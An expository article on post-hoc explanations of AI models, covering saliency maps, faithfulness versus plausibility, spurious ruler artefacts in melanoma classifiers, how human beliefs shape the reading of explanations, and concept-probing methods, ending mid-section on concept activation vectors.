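# Post-hoc explanations of AI models and their relation to human beliefs and concepts

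## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what can it match in a person's mind?

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of why an AI model gave a particular output. It may come from a separate method or from the model itself, and it may be a heatmap over a photograph, a set of scores for the words in a sentence, a list of named concepts or a paragraph of prose. Some models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough for a person to read directly. The most accurate models tend to be harder to understand, and a doctor or fact-checker who uses one wants a reason to accept or reject its answer. For these models, a post-hoc method builds what *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) describes as a simplified picture of how features of the input relate to the prediction, and presents it to the user.

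*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) describes the model to be explained as a chain of functions, $f = f_N \circ \dots \circ f_2 \circ f_1$, in which each step transforms the previous step's output. In a neural network the steps are layers, and training sets the numbers that control them. For any one input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, and the last layer yields the answer. None of these numbers comes with a label. Different chains can also produce the same answer. For example, a model might tell zebras from salmon by stripes and gills or by savannas and rivers, and its answers on ordinary photographs would not show which.

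### The main forms

A saliency map is an image the size of the input in which each pixel's brightness represents how much that pixel contributed to the output. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) stress in *CAMEO*, a study of skin-lesion classifiers, that such a map is about what one particular model used, which may differ from what a clinician would use. The widely used Grad-CAM method computes its maps from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the activations in a late layer change.

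Feature scores serve the same purpose for inputs that come in separate parts, such as words. Each word $x_i$ receives a score $a_i$ for its importance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to compute the scores. One can delete a word and measure how much the output changes, or use gradients again. The LIME method fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour around a single input and uses the simple model's weights as scores. Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.

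Concept scores explain a model's predictions using categories that people can name, rather than pixels or words. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), researchers gather images that show a concept and random images for comparison, find the direction in activation space that separates the two sets, and measure how sensitive the prediction is to that direction. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known skin feature, but TCAV recovered the right feature in only 11 of them.

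Text explanations are free prose. A language model may write one after answering, so that the explanation $z$ depends on both the input and the answer, $z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$. Or it may write out steps before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Sun points out that a coherent chain may still rationalise an answer after the fact, even though the steps are written first.

Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence, which is information from the model such as a gradient, and interpretation, which is the meaning someone attaches to that evidence. For example, someone might see a bright patch on a heatmap and conclude that "the model diagnosed melanoma because of the ragged border." The patch is evidence, and they treat the conclusion as a hypothesis that still needs testing. People often form such hypotheses in the terms they use to describe one another,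 such as beliefs and intentions, which may not correspond to anything in the model's computation.

### Shared concepts and shared beliefs

An explanation can match a person's mind in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may use concepts the person already has, so that they can understand it (vocabulary match). It may also agree with what they already believe about which concepts matter (belief match).

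Dermatology is a good example of the difference because it has an explicit vocabulary. Doctors learn to look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. A single photograph can show the first four, which *SketchXplain* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers with sketches, describes as uneven halves, ragged edges, multiple shades and a width above 6 millimetres.

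Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, audited a melanoma classifier. For each neuron, they collected the image patches that activated it most strongly, and a second model, which handles both images and text, matched the patches to phrases. Some neurons corresponded to "blue-white veil" or "irregular streaks", which a dermatologist would endorse as signs of melanoma. The classifier also used neurons that corresponded to reddened skin, a blue plaster and a "measurement scale bar". Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and the scale bar counted slightly more towards melanoma than against it. Any dermatologist would understand the phrase "measurement scale bar", but none would accept a scale bar as a sign of cancer.

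Conversely, a heatmap centred on a mole matches a dermatologist's belief about where the evidence lies, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the border, the colour or some texture that medicine has no name for. Even an explanation in words may not use the reader's concepts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a language model that describes another model's activations and a second network that reconstructs the activations from the description. These two networks could develop a private code in which each word stands for some direction in activation space. The reconstruction would then succeed even though a human reader would learn nothing from the text.

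### Faithfulness and plausibility

Neither kind of fit shows whether an explanation is true of the model. The field therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language processing, sets out this distinction.

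An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in a case that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. Engineers attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. The training rewards text that resembles what a person would have written, but does not tie that text to the classifier's computation. The result may be harmless in a film recommender. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly describes the explanations that language models give of their own answers as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

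An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, though this is less often a problem in practice. A complete printout of a network's arithmetic would be faithful but would convince nobody. The private code above is a shorter example, if the reconstruction is accurate. More interesting cases are faithful explanations that people can easily read but find absurd, because the model did something absurd.

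Plausibility and belief match overlap but are not identical. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, most studies measure plausibility either by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with one that a person gave. The comparison comes close to measuring belief match, with the annotator's beliefs as the standard. Ratings also depend on other things, such as how fluent the explanation is, since fluent prose may convince a reader who had no prior view. They vary with the rater too, and an explanation that satisfies a patient may make no sense to a dermatologist.

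Ratings cannot measure faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input instead. They remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's confidence drops (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency). Sun notes that deletions can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data and may test for only one kind of dependence. Still, the results of these tests can differ from human agreement in practice. When Sun compared three types of text highlight, the type that links phrases across the input did best on most properties, but it showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotators.

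Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will deviate from what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or region of inputs.

### The ruler in the photograph

Photographs of skin lesions sometimes include a small ruler that shows the scale. Attia and Mukherjee explain that doctors are more likely to measure a lesion they find suspicious, so rulers appear more often next to cancers even though a ruler is not part of the lesion. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made what they call a very rough count in a public collection of skin images and found some sort of measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. In a collection with 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images, as theirs had,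 about 23% of the photographs with a ruler would be malignant, compared with about 10% of those without. The networks they trained learned to use this correlation.

Suppose a classifier usually bases its answer on the lesion in a photograph but sometimes on the ruler. It labels one photograph "melanoma", and a dermatologist receives that answer with a heatmap. The dermatologist believes that the lesion's border matters and the ruler does not. Four things can happen.

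| What drove the output | What the heatmap marks | Faithful? | Matches belief? | Likely effect on the dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion's border | The border | Yes | Yes | Accepts the model's grounds, rightly |
| The ruler | The ruler | Yes | No | Discovers the fault |
| The ruler | The border | No | Yes | Accepts the model's grounds, wrongly |
| The lesion's border | The ruler | No | No | Suspects a fault that did not affect this output |

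The dermatologist sees only the heatmap. A map that highlights the border looks the same whether the border or the ruler drove the output, so its agreement with the dermatologist's belief doesn't show which one did. Only a faithful map that contradicts this belief reveals the fault. The classifier's accuracy may not reveal it either, because the lesion beside the ruler may well be a melanoma, in which case the classifier is right for a bad reason. It errs when the ruler is beside a harmless mole. The ink that surgeons draw on skin is a related artefact, and it can cause many such errors. Rahman and colleagues cite a result in which these markings cut a certified network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly clears, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

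A map can highlight a ruler that the classifier didn't use, because the explanation method itself may respond to the ruler's edges. Attia and Mukherjee report that Grad-CAM++, a variant of the gradient method, responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and consistently highlighted the ruler in the corner of their images. Classifiers also tend to rely on rulers, so some of the highlighting may faithfully reflect the classifier and some may come from the method.

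*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) holds that a map on the lesion does not yet justify a prediction, whereas a map that is clearly on an irrelevant region could signal a prediction to ignore. The caution about maps on the lesion seems right. But ignoring a prediction because its map falls on the ruler is sensible only if the map is faithful. To check this, one can cover the ruler, run the classifier again and see whether the melanoma score falls. Dreyer and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse, pasting rulers and plasters into clean photographs. They also tried to repair their classifier by removing the 40 neurons, out of 512 in one layer, that they had linked to artefacts. The classifier remained highly sensitive to artefacts, and only retraining on altered images strongly reduced that sensitivity. The labelled neurons had helped reveal a real fault, but apparently were not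 responsible for all of it.

An explanation that clashes with a person's beliefs is not necessarily faulty. The dermatologist can tell from the map on the ruler that the model is at fault, because they know why rulers appear in photographs. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) distinguishes between a person's understanding of the task, of the model's outputs and of the model's errors. Chen argues that without human intuitions to draw on, explanations may improve understanding of what the model will output but cannot improve understanding of the task or the errors. The same belief that makes a false map on the border persuasive therefore lets a dermatologist recognise a true map on the ruler as a warning. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), which calls a match with belief "alignment", tested the four combinations in an experiment with doctors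 and computer science students.

### Understanding or persuasion

The central question is whether explanations that better match people's beliefs and concepts help them understand a model or only persuade them. Researchers disagree about whether plausibility should be a goal, but they can measure how explanations affect people.

The most direct measure of understanding is forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and, without access to the model, predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For text, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related test, counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether people can predict a model's behaviour from the explanations it gives. A dermatologist who has learned about the ruler should be able to predict that the model may label a harmless mole beside one "melanoma".

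Detecting a model's wrong answers is a different skill from predicting its outputs, since someone may know exactly what a model will output without knowing whether it is correct. Löfström and colleagues, who reviewed fifteen surveys of the field, treat error detection as part of "appropriate trust", in which the ideal user accepts every correct prediction and rejects every erroneous one. They found no agreed threshold for how close to this ideal a user must come. Users' success at detecting errors does not show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached its answers.

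Reliance is how often people accept a model's answers. It is hard to interpret on its own, because a person who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will catch none of its errors. Studies therefore need to distinguish how often people accept correct answers from how often they accept wrong ones, which is overreliance.

Finally, researchers ask people how well they feel they understand the model. Self-rated understanding is easy to collect, but it is the measure that a persuasive explanation can most easily distort. After seeing a heatmap that falsely highlights the lesion's border, our dermatologist would probably report a good understanding of the classifier, then mispredict its output for the next harmless mole beside a ruler.

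## How do people's beliefs shape what they take from an explanation?

Two people can draw different conclusions from the same saliency map because each interprets it using what they already believe. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) developed a mathematical theory that predicts these conclusions. The theory says that people start by assuming the AI will answer as they would. They then compare its explanation with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and shift their guess towards the answer whose explanation is more similar to the AI's.

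The starting assumption, called belief projection, comes from research on how people understand each other. People who know nothing about another person's preferences tend to assume those preferences resemble their own. Yang and colleagues expected people to treat an AI the same way, since earlier experiments had found that people respond to computers socially and attribute personalities to them.

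### Comparing the AI's map with one's own

Suppose a person sees an image $x$ and a saliency map $e$, and must guess which label $c$ the AI gave. Their belief before seeing the map is the prior, $P(c \mid x)$. Bayes' rule gives their belief afterwards:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The likelihood $p(e \mid c, x)$ is how strongly the person would expect this particular map if the AI had chosen label $c$. In the theory it depends on the map $e^P_c$ that the person would have drawn to justify $c$:

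$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c)\right)\right]$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the two maps diverge. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less alike. The theory measures similarity as the cosine between the maps, with $i$ running over the pixels:

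$$\mathrm{sim}(e, e^P_c) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_{c,i})^2}}$$

This equals 1 when the maps have the same pattern and 0 when they highlight no pixels in common.

In an example with invented numbers, a person is 80% sure that the AI chose label A over label B, and $\lambda$ is 5. The AI's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map the person would draw for A and 0.7 to the one they would draw for B. The likelihoods are then $5e^{-4} \approx 0.092$ for A and $5e^{-1.5} \approx 1.116$ for B. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.073 for A and 0.223 for B, so belief in A falls from 0.8 to $0.073/(0.073 + 0.223) \approx 0.25$.

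With two labels, the heatmap multiplies the odds of A by $\exp[\lambda(\mathrm{sim}_A - \mathrm{sim}_B)]$, so only the difference between the two similarities matters. A dermatologist would probably circle a skin lesion whether the label was "melanoma" or "harmless". A heatmap on the lesion would therefore resemble both of their own maps and should hardly change their guess about the AI's output. A heatmap on a ruler in the photo would resemble neither, so under the formula it would also leave the guess unchanged, although a dermatologist would take it as a warning. The theory covers how people guess an AI's answer, and it leaves out the background knowledge behind such a warning. It also leaves out whether the heatmap is faithful to the model, since the formula depends only on the map's appearance.

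To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and a standard image classifier, which labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. In each trial, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given. One label was always correct. If the classifier had made a mistake, the other label was its answer, and if not, the other was a label it often confused with the correct one. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, while 46 others also saw saliency maps. To make the maps, the researchers covered each photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier confident in the label.

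In a separate task, people drew the maps they themselves would have given. For the correct label, 65 people outlined the object, and for the other label, 72 people outlined the regions they believed a "robot" had attended to. The researchers averaged these drawings and used the control group's answers as the prior.

Without explanations, participants expected the model to choose the correct label in 73% of trials. This fits belief projection, because people find such photographs easy and would have chosen the correct label themselves. It would also fit a simpler belief that AI systems are usually accurate. The experiment cannot separate the two because participants' own answers nearly always match the correct ones.

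The maps helped people predict the AI's answer when it was wrong, raising the share of guesses that matched its answer from about 33% to 47%. But that is still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels, so the maps did not fully overcome people's expectation that the AI would be right. When the AI was correct, the share of matching guesses fell slightly, from about 86% to 83%, presumably because the classifier sometimes still relied on strange parts of the image. In total, 33 of the 89 maps made people's predictions less accurate.

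The average effect was a gain of 8 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen images so that the AI got two thirds of them wrong. For an AI that is right nine times in ten, the same effects would roughly cancel out, because a gain of 14 points on the tenth of images it gets wrong and a loss of 3 points on the rest average to a loss of about 1 point.

The theory's predictions closely matched people's responses across images, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Some of this agreement comes from the prior, which the researchers had measured on the same images, so it is more informative to compare the full theory with a version that uses only the prior. The full theory's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024). It was also lower than that of a version that added up raw pixel differences, but only by 0.005. These improvements are modest, but they suggest that people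 compare an AI's map with something like their own.

However, the evidence is about averages, because the people who drew maps were not the people who guessed. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the correct labels because their drawings differed too much from the consensus. This was meant to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some who saw the image differently.

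### What if the reader has no relevant beliefs?

Participants in Yang and colleagues' study already knew what toasters and quills look like. Chen, Feng, Sharma and Tan asked what an explanation could teach someone with no such knowledge of the task.

Their framework defines the task, the model and the model's errors as separate functions. The task function $f$ gives the correct answer $Y = f(X)$ for an input $X$. The model $g$ gives a prediction $\hat{Y} = g(X)$. The error $z(X)$ is 1 when $f(X) \neq g(X)$ and 0 otherwise. A person has their own approximation of each function. They also bring "task-specific intuitions", which may be mistaken. For example, a radiologist draws on knowledge of where the prostate is and how tumours look on a scan.

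Chen's team proved two theorems about explanations that a method computes from the model alone, as gradient methods and LIME do.

**Theorem 1.** When people cannot see the model's prediction, such an explanation can improve their understanding of the model's outputs.

Before seeing the explanation, the person has no information about $g$, so given the input, their guess is statistically independent of the model's output. Because the explanation depends on $g$, it creates a connection between the guess and the output.

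**Theorem 2.** When people can see the model's prediction, such an explanation can further improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors only if they have relevant intuitions.

In some tasks, such as recognising everyday objects, people already know the right answer, so they can see whether the model is wrong without an explanation. In other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, they do not know the answer. Once the model and the input are fixed, the explanation is independent of the correct answer and therefore of the model's error. The prediction is already the model's best guess, so someone without intuitions can do no better than follow it. On these tasks, a person and a model together can therefore outperform both the person alone and the model alone only if the person contributes some intuitions.

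Chen illustrates this with an alien who knows no human language and uses a model that sorts articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model labelled "sports". The alien can learn that the model associates that string of symbols with the label, and can use this association to predict the model's next output. But the alien cannot learn what sports are, or tell whether the label is wrong.

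The theorem about errors rests on strong assumptions. It considers one new input at a time, and it assumes that the model contains no information that could improve its own prediction. A real network may well compute something useful that its final answer ignores, and an explanation that revealed it could help even the alien. The theorem also excludes explanations that draw on the correct answers. Chen's team suggest, for example, telling people that a model is 90% accurate when it treats a certain word as important. That figure comes from checking the model against known answers, so it can inform even someone without intuitions.

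The theorem about outputs concerns what a perfectly rational reader could learn. The 33 maps that made Yang and colleagues' participants worse at prediction illustrate that real readers may draw the wrong conclusion from information that could have helped them.

People who have intuitions about a task can use an explanation to judge whether the model relied on a relevant feature and used it in the right direction. For instance, an explanation may show that a model predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely would suspect an error. How much this helps depends on whether the belief is true and whether it is relevant to the model's mistakes.

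People can wrongly reject an explanation because it conflicts with their beliefs. For example, explanations of a model that detects fake hotel reviews highlight the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review is fake. The word may be a real clue, because the fake reviews in the dataset came from writers paid to describe Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. But most people would think a city's name is irrelevant and suspect a fault in the model. If they trust that intuition, they will reject a sound prediction, whereas working out the reason may teach them something about fake reviews. The conflict with their beliefs can't show them whether the model is at fault, because it would look the same either way.

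### How much do intuitions matter in practice?

Chen's team also ran a Wizard-of-Oz experiment with 242 people, who saw what appeared to be a working AI but was actually a set of outputs the researchers had written in advance. This let the researchers control exactly how each explanation related to people's intuitions. Participants saw a person's age and education and decided whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw the supposed AI's prediction and which of the two features was more important to that prediction.

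Chen's team replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B" for 106 participants, which removed most of the intuitions they could have used. This group agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, while the 136 people who saw the real names agreed with 54.32%. The researchers conclude that people without strong intuitions tend to rely on the AI. However, the size of the gap depends on the study's design. Half of the predictions, such as a low income for a young person with a master's degree, went against what the researchers expected people to believe. If every prediction had matched those expectations, the group that saw the real names would probably have agreed more often than the other group.

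The researchers then looked at the 70 people who said that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

| What the AI predicted for someone young with a master's degree | Feature highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.71% |
| High income | Age | 83.57% |
| Low income | Age | 25.00% |
| Low income | Education | 22.14% |

(The figures also include the mirror-image case of an older person with little schooling.)

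The first two rows best isolate the effect of the explanation because the prediction is the same and only the highlighted feature changes. An explanation that fitted people's beliefs raised agreement by about 7 points, which was statistically significant ($p = 0.017$) but amounts to ten judgements out of 140. A prediction that contradicted their beliefs lowered agreement by about 60 points or more. Chen warns against attributing these drops to the explanations, since participants might have rejected the predictions without reading any explanation.

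In this experiment, people's beliefs about the answer mattered far more than their beliefs about the reasons for it. But the participants could easily form their own view from two features, and a person facing a harder case might rely more on the explanation. The study also measured agreement with an invented AI, so it could not show whether anyone had understood a model. Chen's team say that the study does not directly validate their theorems.

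### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

People also explain what others do in everyday life through beliefs, desires, intentions and character traits, which psychologists call folk psychology. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation for AI researchers, Miller (2018) argues that people will expect explanations of AI in the same terms. Miller cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Folk psychology may not identify the true causes even of human behaviour, as Miller points out, but people use it to model and predict one another.

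Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, examined how this habit affects explanations of AI. They give the example of a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so it was driving too fast when a hidden bump threw it off the road. A person would distinguish the sign and the debris, which led the car to represent the limit as 50 km/h, from the bump, which affected the outcome without changing that representation. The person would also contrast the crash with a case where the camera was clean and the car read the sign correctly.

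Jacovi and colleagues reviewed common explanation methods and found that each left out at least one of these parts. They worry that readers will guess what is missing without realizing they are guessing.

Suppose a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". The highlight shows that the word mattered, but not how the model interpreted it. One reader may assume the model responded to a nationality and expect it to treat "Best Indian I've ever had!" the same way. Another may assume it responded to a type of food and expect the same for "Best fish I've ever had!" One or both of these predictions may be wrong.

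Concept explanations have the opposite gap, because they name something inside the model but do not show which part of the input caused it. For example, an explanation might report that a classifier detected "whiskers" in a photograph of a cat. If the cat has whiskers, almost any reader will assume that they were the cause, although the classifier may have responded to long blades of grass behind the cat. Only a photograph with similar grass and no whiskers would reveal the mistake. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the reader has supplied an interpretation and treated it as evidence.

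Even people trained in AI seem to attribute human-like thought to AI systems. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which both computer science students who specialised in AI and people without that training did this. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language.

In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, a position paper on language models, Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that everyone who uses language has a strong intuitive model of how it works. This makes language models particularly difficult to explain, because readers use their intuitions to fill in a partial explanation, even though a language model may process the same words very differently. According to the paper, readers given a faithful explanation may accept it because it fits their expectations, revise their expectations to fit it, or explain the mismatch away. Readers who accept an unfaithful explanation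 will end up with false beliefs about the model, though scepticism protects against this.

Jacovi and colleagues propose judging an explanation by whether it gives people a coherent picture of the model, meaning one that further observations do not contradict. On this view, faithfulness helps but is not strictly necessary, and people should be able to question the system and correct their picture as they go. This standard is demanding if people test enough varied cases, since a false picture should eventually fail, but weak if they stop early. For example, if a classifier also relies on rulers in the photographs, a dermatologist who believes it uses only lesion borders could see hundreds of photographs without rulers and never find a contradiction.

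### Simplicity, coherence and the feeling of understanding

People who must choose between several explanations of a model are unlikely to choose neutrally. According to Miller, people judge explanations partly by whether the explanations fit their prior beliefs, and they tend to prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and account for more events. In one experiment described in Miller's survey, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant over one that combined three causes: she had stopped exercising, had glandular fever and had caught a stomach virus.

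That preference might be sensible, since three separate misfortunes are usually less likely than one common cause. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) tried to separate simplicity from probability. Participants diagnosed imaginary aliens with imaginary diseases, so that they could not rely on medical knowledge. An alien had two symptoms, which could be explained by either one disease or a combination of two. When participants were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease, and many of them said that it seemed more likely.

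Other participants received figures for how common each disease was. Lombrozo found that they needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour two diseases over one. People who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. However, participants did choose the two-disease explanation when the probabilities clearly supported it.

These experiments were about diseases, and their results may not apply to AI. If people also prefer simple explanations of AI, that is a problem for explaining neural networks, whose outputs often depend on many features at once. Dreyer and colleagues found that removing the neurons linked to artefacts such as rulers did not fix their classifier. A reader drawn to a simple explanation of its mistakes, such as "It looked at the ruler", would have expected that repair to work.

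The explanations people like best may also differ from the ones they learn most from. Miller describes a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people explanations of a song recommender, some more accurate or more complete than others. People understood the system best with explanations that were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to use. Accurate explanations that left out many of the causes were the least popular and prompted more requests for clarification. People who prefer simple explanations may therefore still find a short one unsatisfying, particularly when they need to work with the system afterwards.

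People are also poor judges of how much they have understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. Their ratings fell after they tried to write out, step by step, how each device worked, and fell again after they were asked a specific question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

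Greta Warren and colleagues later found something similar with an AI system that predicted whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Some participants read explanations such as "John was over the limit because he drank many units", while others read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer. People who read the second kind found the explanations more satisfying and trusted the system more. Both kinds made people better at predicting the system's decisions, but neither helped more than the other.

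Asking people to explain how a decision is made may correct some of this overconfidence, though perhaps less when an AI makes the decision than when a human does. Romain Cadario and colleagues asked people how well they understood how a doctor, or an AI, identifies a potentially cancerous skin blemish. Trying to explain the process lowered people's ratings more for the doctor than for the AI, possibly because they had initially claimed to understand the doctor better, since they could imagine making the diagnosis themselves.

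### Are these explanations reasons?

In folk psychology, reasons differ from causes. For example, Miller notes that we ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but ask what caused them to fall over. A reason belongs to the person who acts, and it shows why the action made sense to them. People often describe explanations of AI as though they gave reasons of this kind.

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025), Graff argues that explanations of AI models do not give reasons for the models' decisions on either of the main philosophical accounts of reasons. On one account, reasons are causal states or dispositions of the person who acts. But acting for a reason also involves taking something to count in favour of the action, and it is unclear how a neural network's states could amount to such an attitude. On the other account, giving a reason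 means interpreting a decision in a way that shows it in a good light from the decision-maker's perspective. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, and someone who can accurately answer questions about why those concerns support the decision. Graff holds that neural networks and the methods that explain them do not meet these conditions.

A doctor who says "I suspected melanoma because the border was ragged" can also explain why ragged borders are worrying and admit that they should have looked more closely at the colour. A heatmap shows, at best, that certain pixels affected a score. Graff would therefore treat a heatmap as a causal explanation, and warns that talking about an AI's reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on AI too much.

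Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, takes the opposite view. People usually justify their decisions, including official ones with serious consequences, by citing their beliefs and desires, and nobody expects a full account of their neurons. Zerilli argues that similar explanations of automated decisions will often be enough, provided that they track how the system behaves. Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also favour explanations that give reasons, as a way to keep a human in meaningful control of a decision. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison with humans, arguing that human and AI decisions are not equally opaque. The reasons people give can regulate what they do, but explanations of AI lack this feature. A doctor who has cited a ragged border has some obligation to treat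 the next ragged border the same way, but a heatmap places no such constraint on a classifier.

The disagreement is partly about what "reason" means, but people can test whether an explanation meets Zerilli's condition that it must track behaviour. Suppose a dermatologist says the classifier "thinks ragged borders are dangerous". If this helps them predict its output across many photographs, including those with rulers, it is a useful shorthand even if Graff is right that the classifier has no reasons. The shorthand may sound natural, but it is false if covering the ruler changes the output and smoothing the border does not.

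## How are a model's internals tied to concepts that people name in advance?

To find out whether a classifier relies on ragged borders, someone has to find what in its activations corresponds to ragged borders and then check whether that affects its output. One family of methods starts from a list of concepts that people already use and searches the model for each one. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe this as translation between two spaces. The model works in a space $E_m$ whose axes are things like pixels and activations, people think in a space $E_h$ whose axes are concepts, and an interpretation is a function $g: E_m \to E_h$. They accept that this function may leave some of the model's behaviour unexplained and will never cover every concept people have.

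These methods produce explanations in familiar words because people supply the list of concepts. The model may not use those concepts, and much of the later work tests whether it does.

### Matching single units to labelled regions

An early approach was to study one unit at a time. A unit in an image network applies the same filter all over a picture and produces a small grid of activations, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these grids with images labelled for more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels covered specific pixels, so they showed where in each image a lamp or a leg was.

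For each unit $k$, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and marks the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. It then compares this region with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ for each concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

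Suppose a unit's active regions cover 10,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. The score is $3{,}000/15{,}000 = 0.2$. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and kept the concept with the highest score. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their area. A "lamp detector" may therefore respond mostly to other things. Other thresholds changed how many detectors they counted but not how the networks ranked.

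People found the labels reasonable, at least in the later layers. For units that people had been able to describe, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the method can only assign labels from its collection, which had few words for the simple patterns found there. The method also labeled one unit a "crosswalk" detector where a person had written "horizontal lines", so someone who read the automatic label would not expect the unit to respond to a window blind.

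Bau and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of units match concepts as well as single units do. They randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, so that each new "unit" was a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%. Yet a network whose next layer undid the rotation would give exactly the same answers as the original, so a network's accuracy doesn't show whether its units match human concepts.

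### Linear probes

A network may also spread a concept over many units. To find such concepts, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe estimates the probability that a concept is present from a weighted sum of the activations $h$:

$$P(c = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool to study what each layer contributes. They found that the classes a network had learned became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Kim and colleagues later found that probes could detect simple concepts such as colours in every layer, but detected objects and people better in deeper layers.

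### Concept activation vectors

A probe shows that a concept can be read from a layer. Kim and colleagues used the probe's direction to measure how the concept affects an output. Their method tests whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" as follows.

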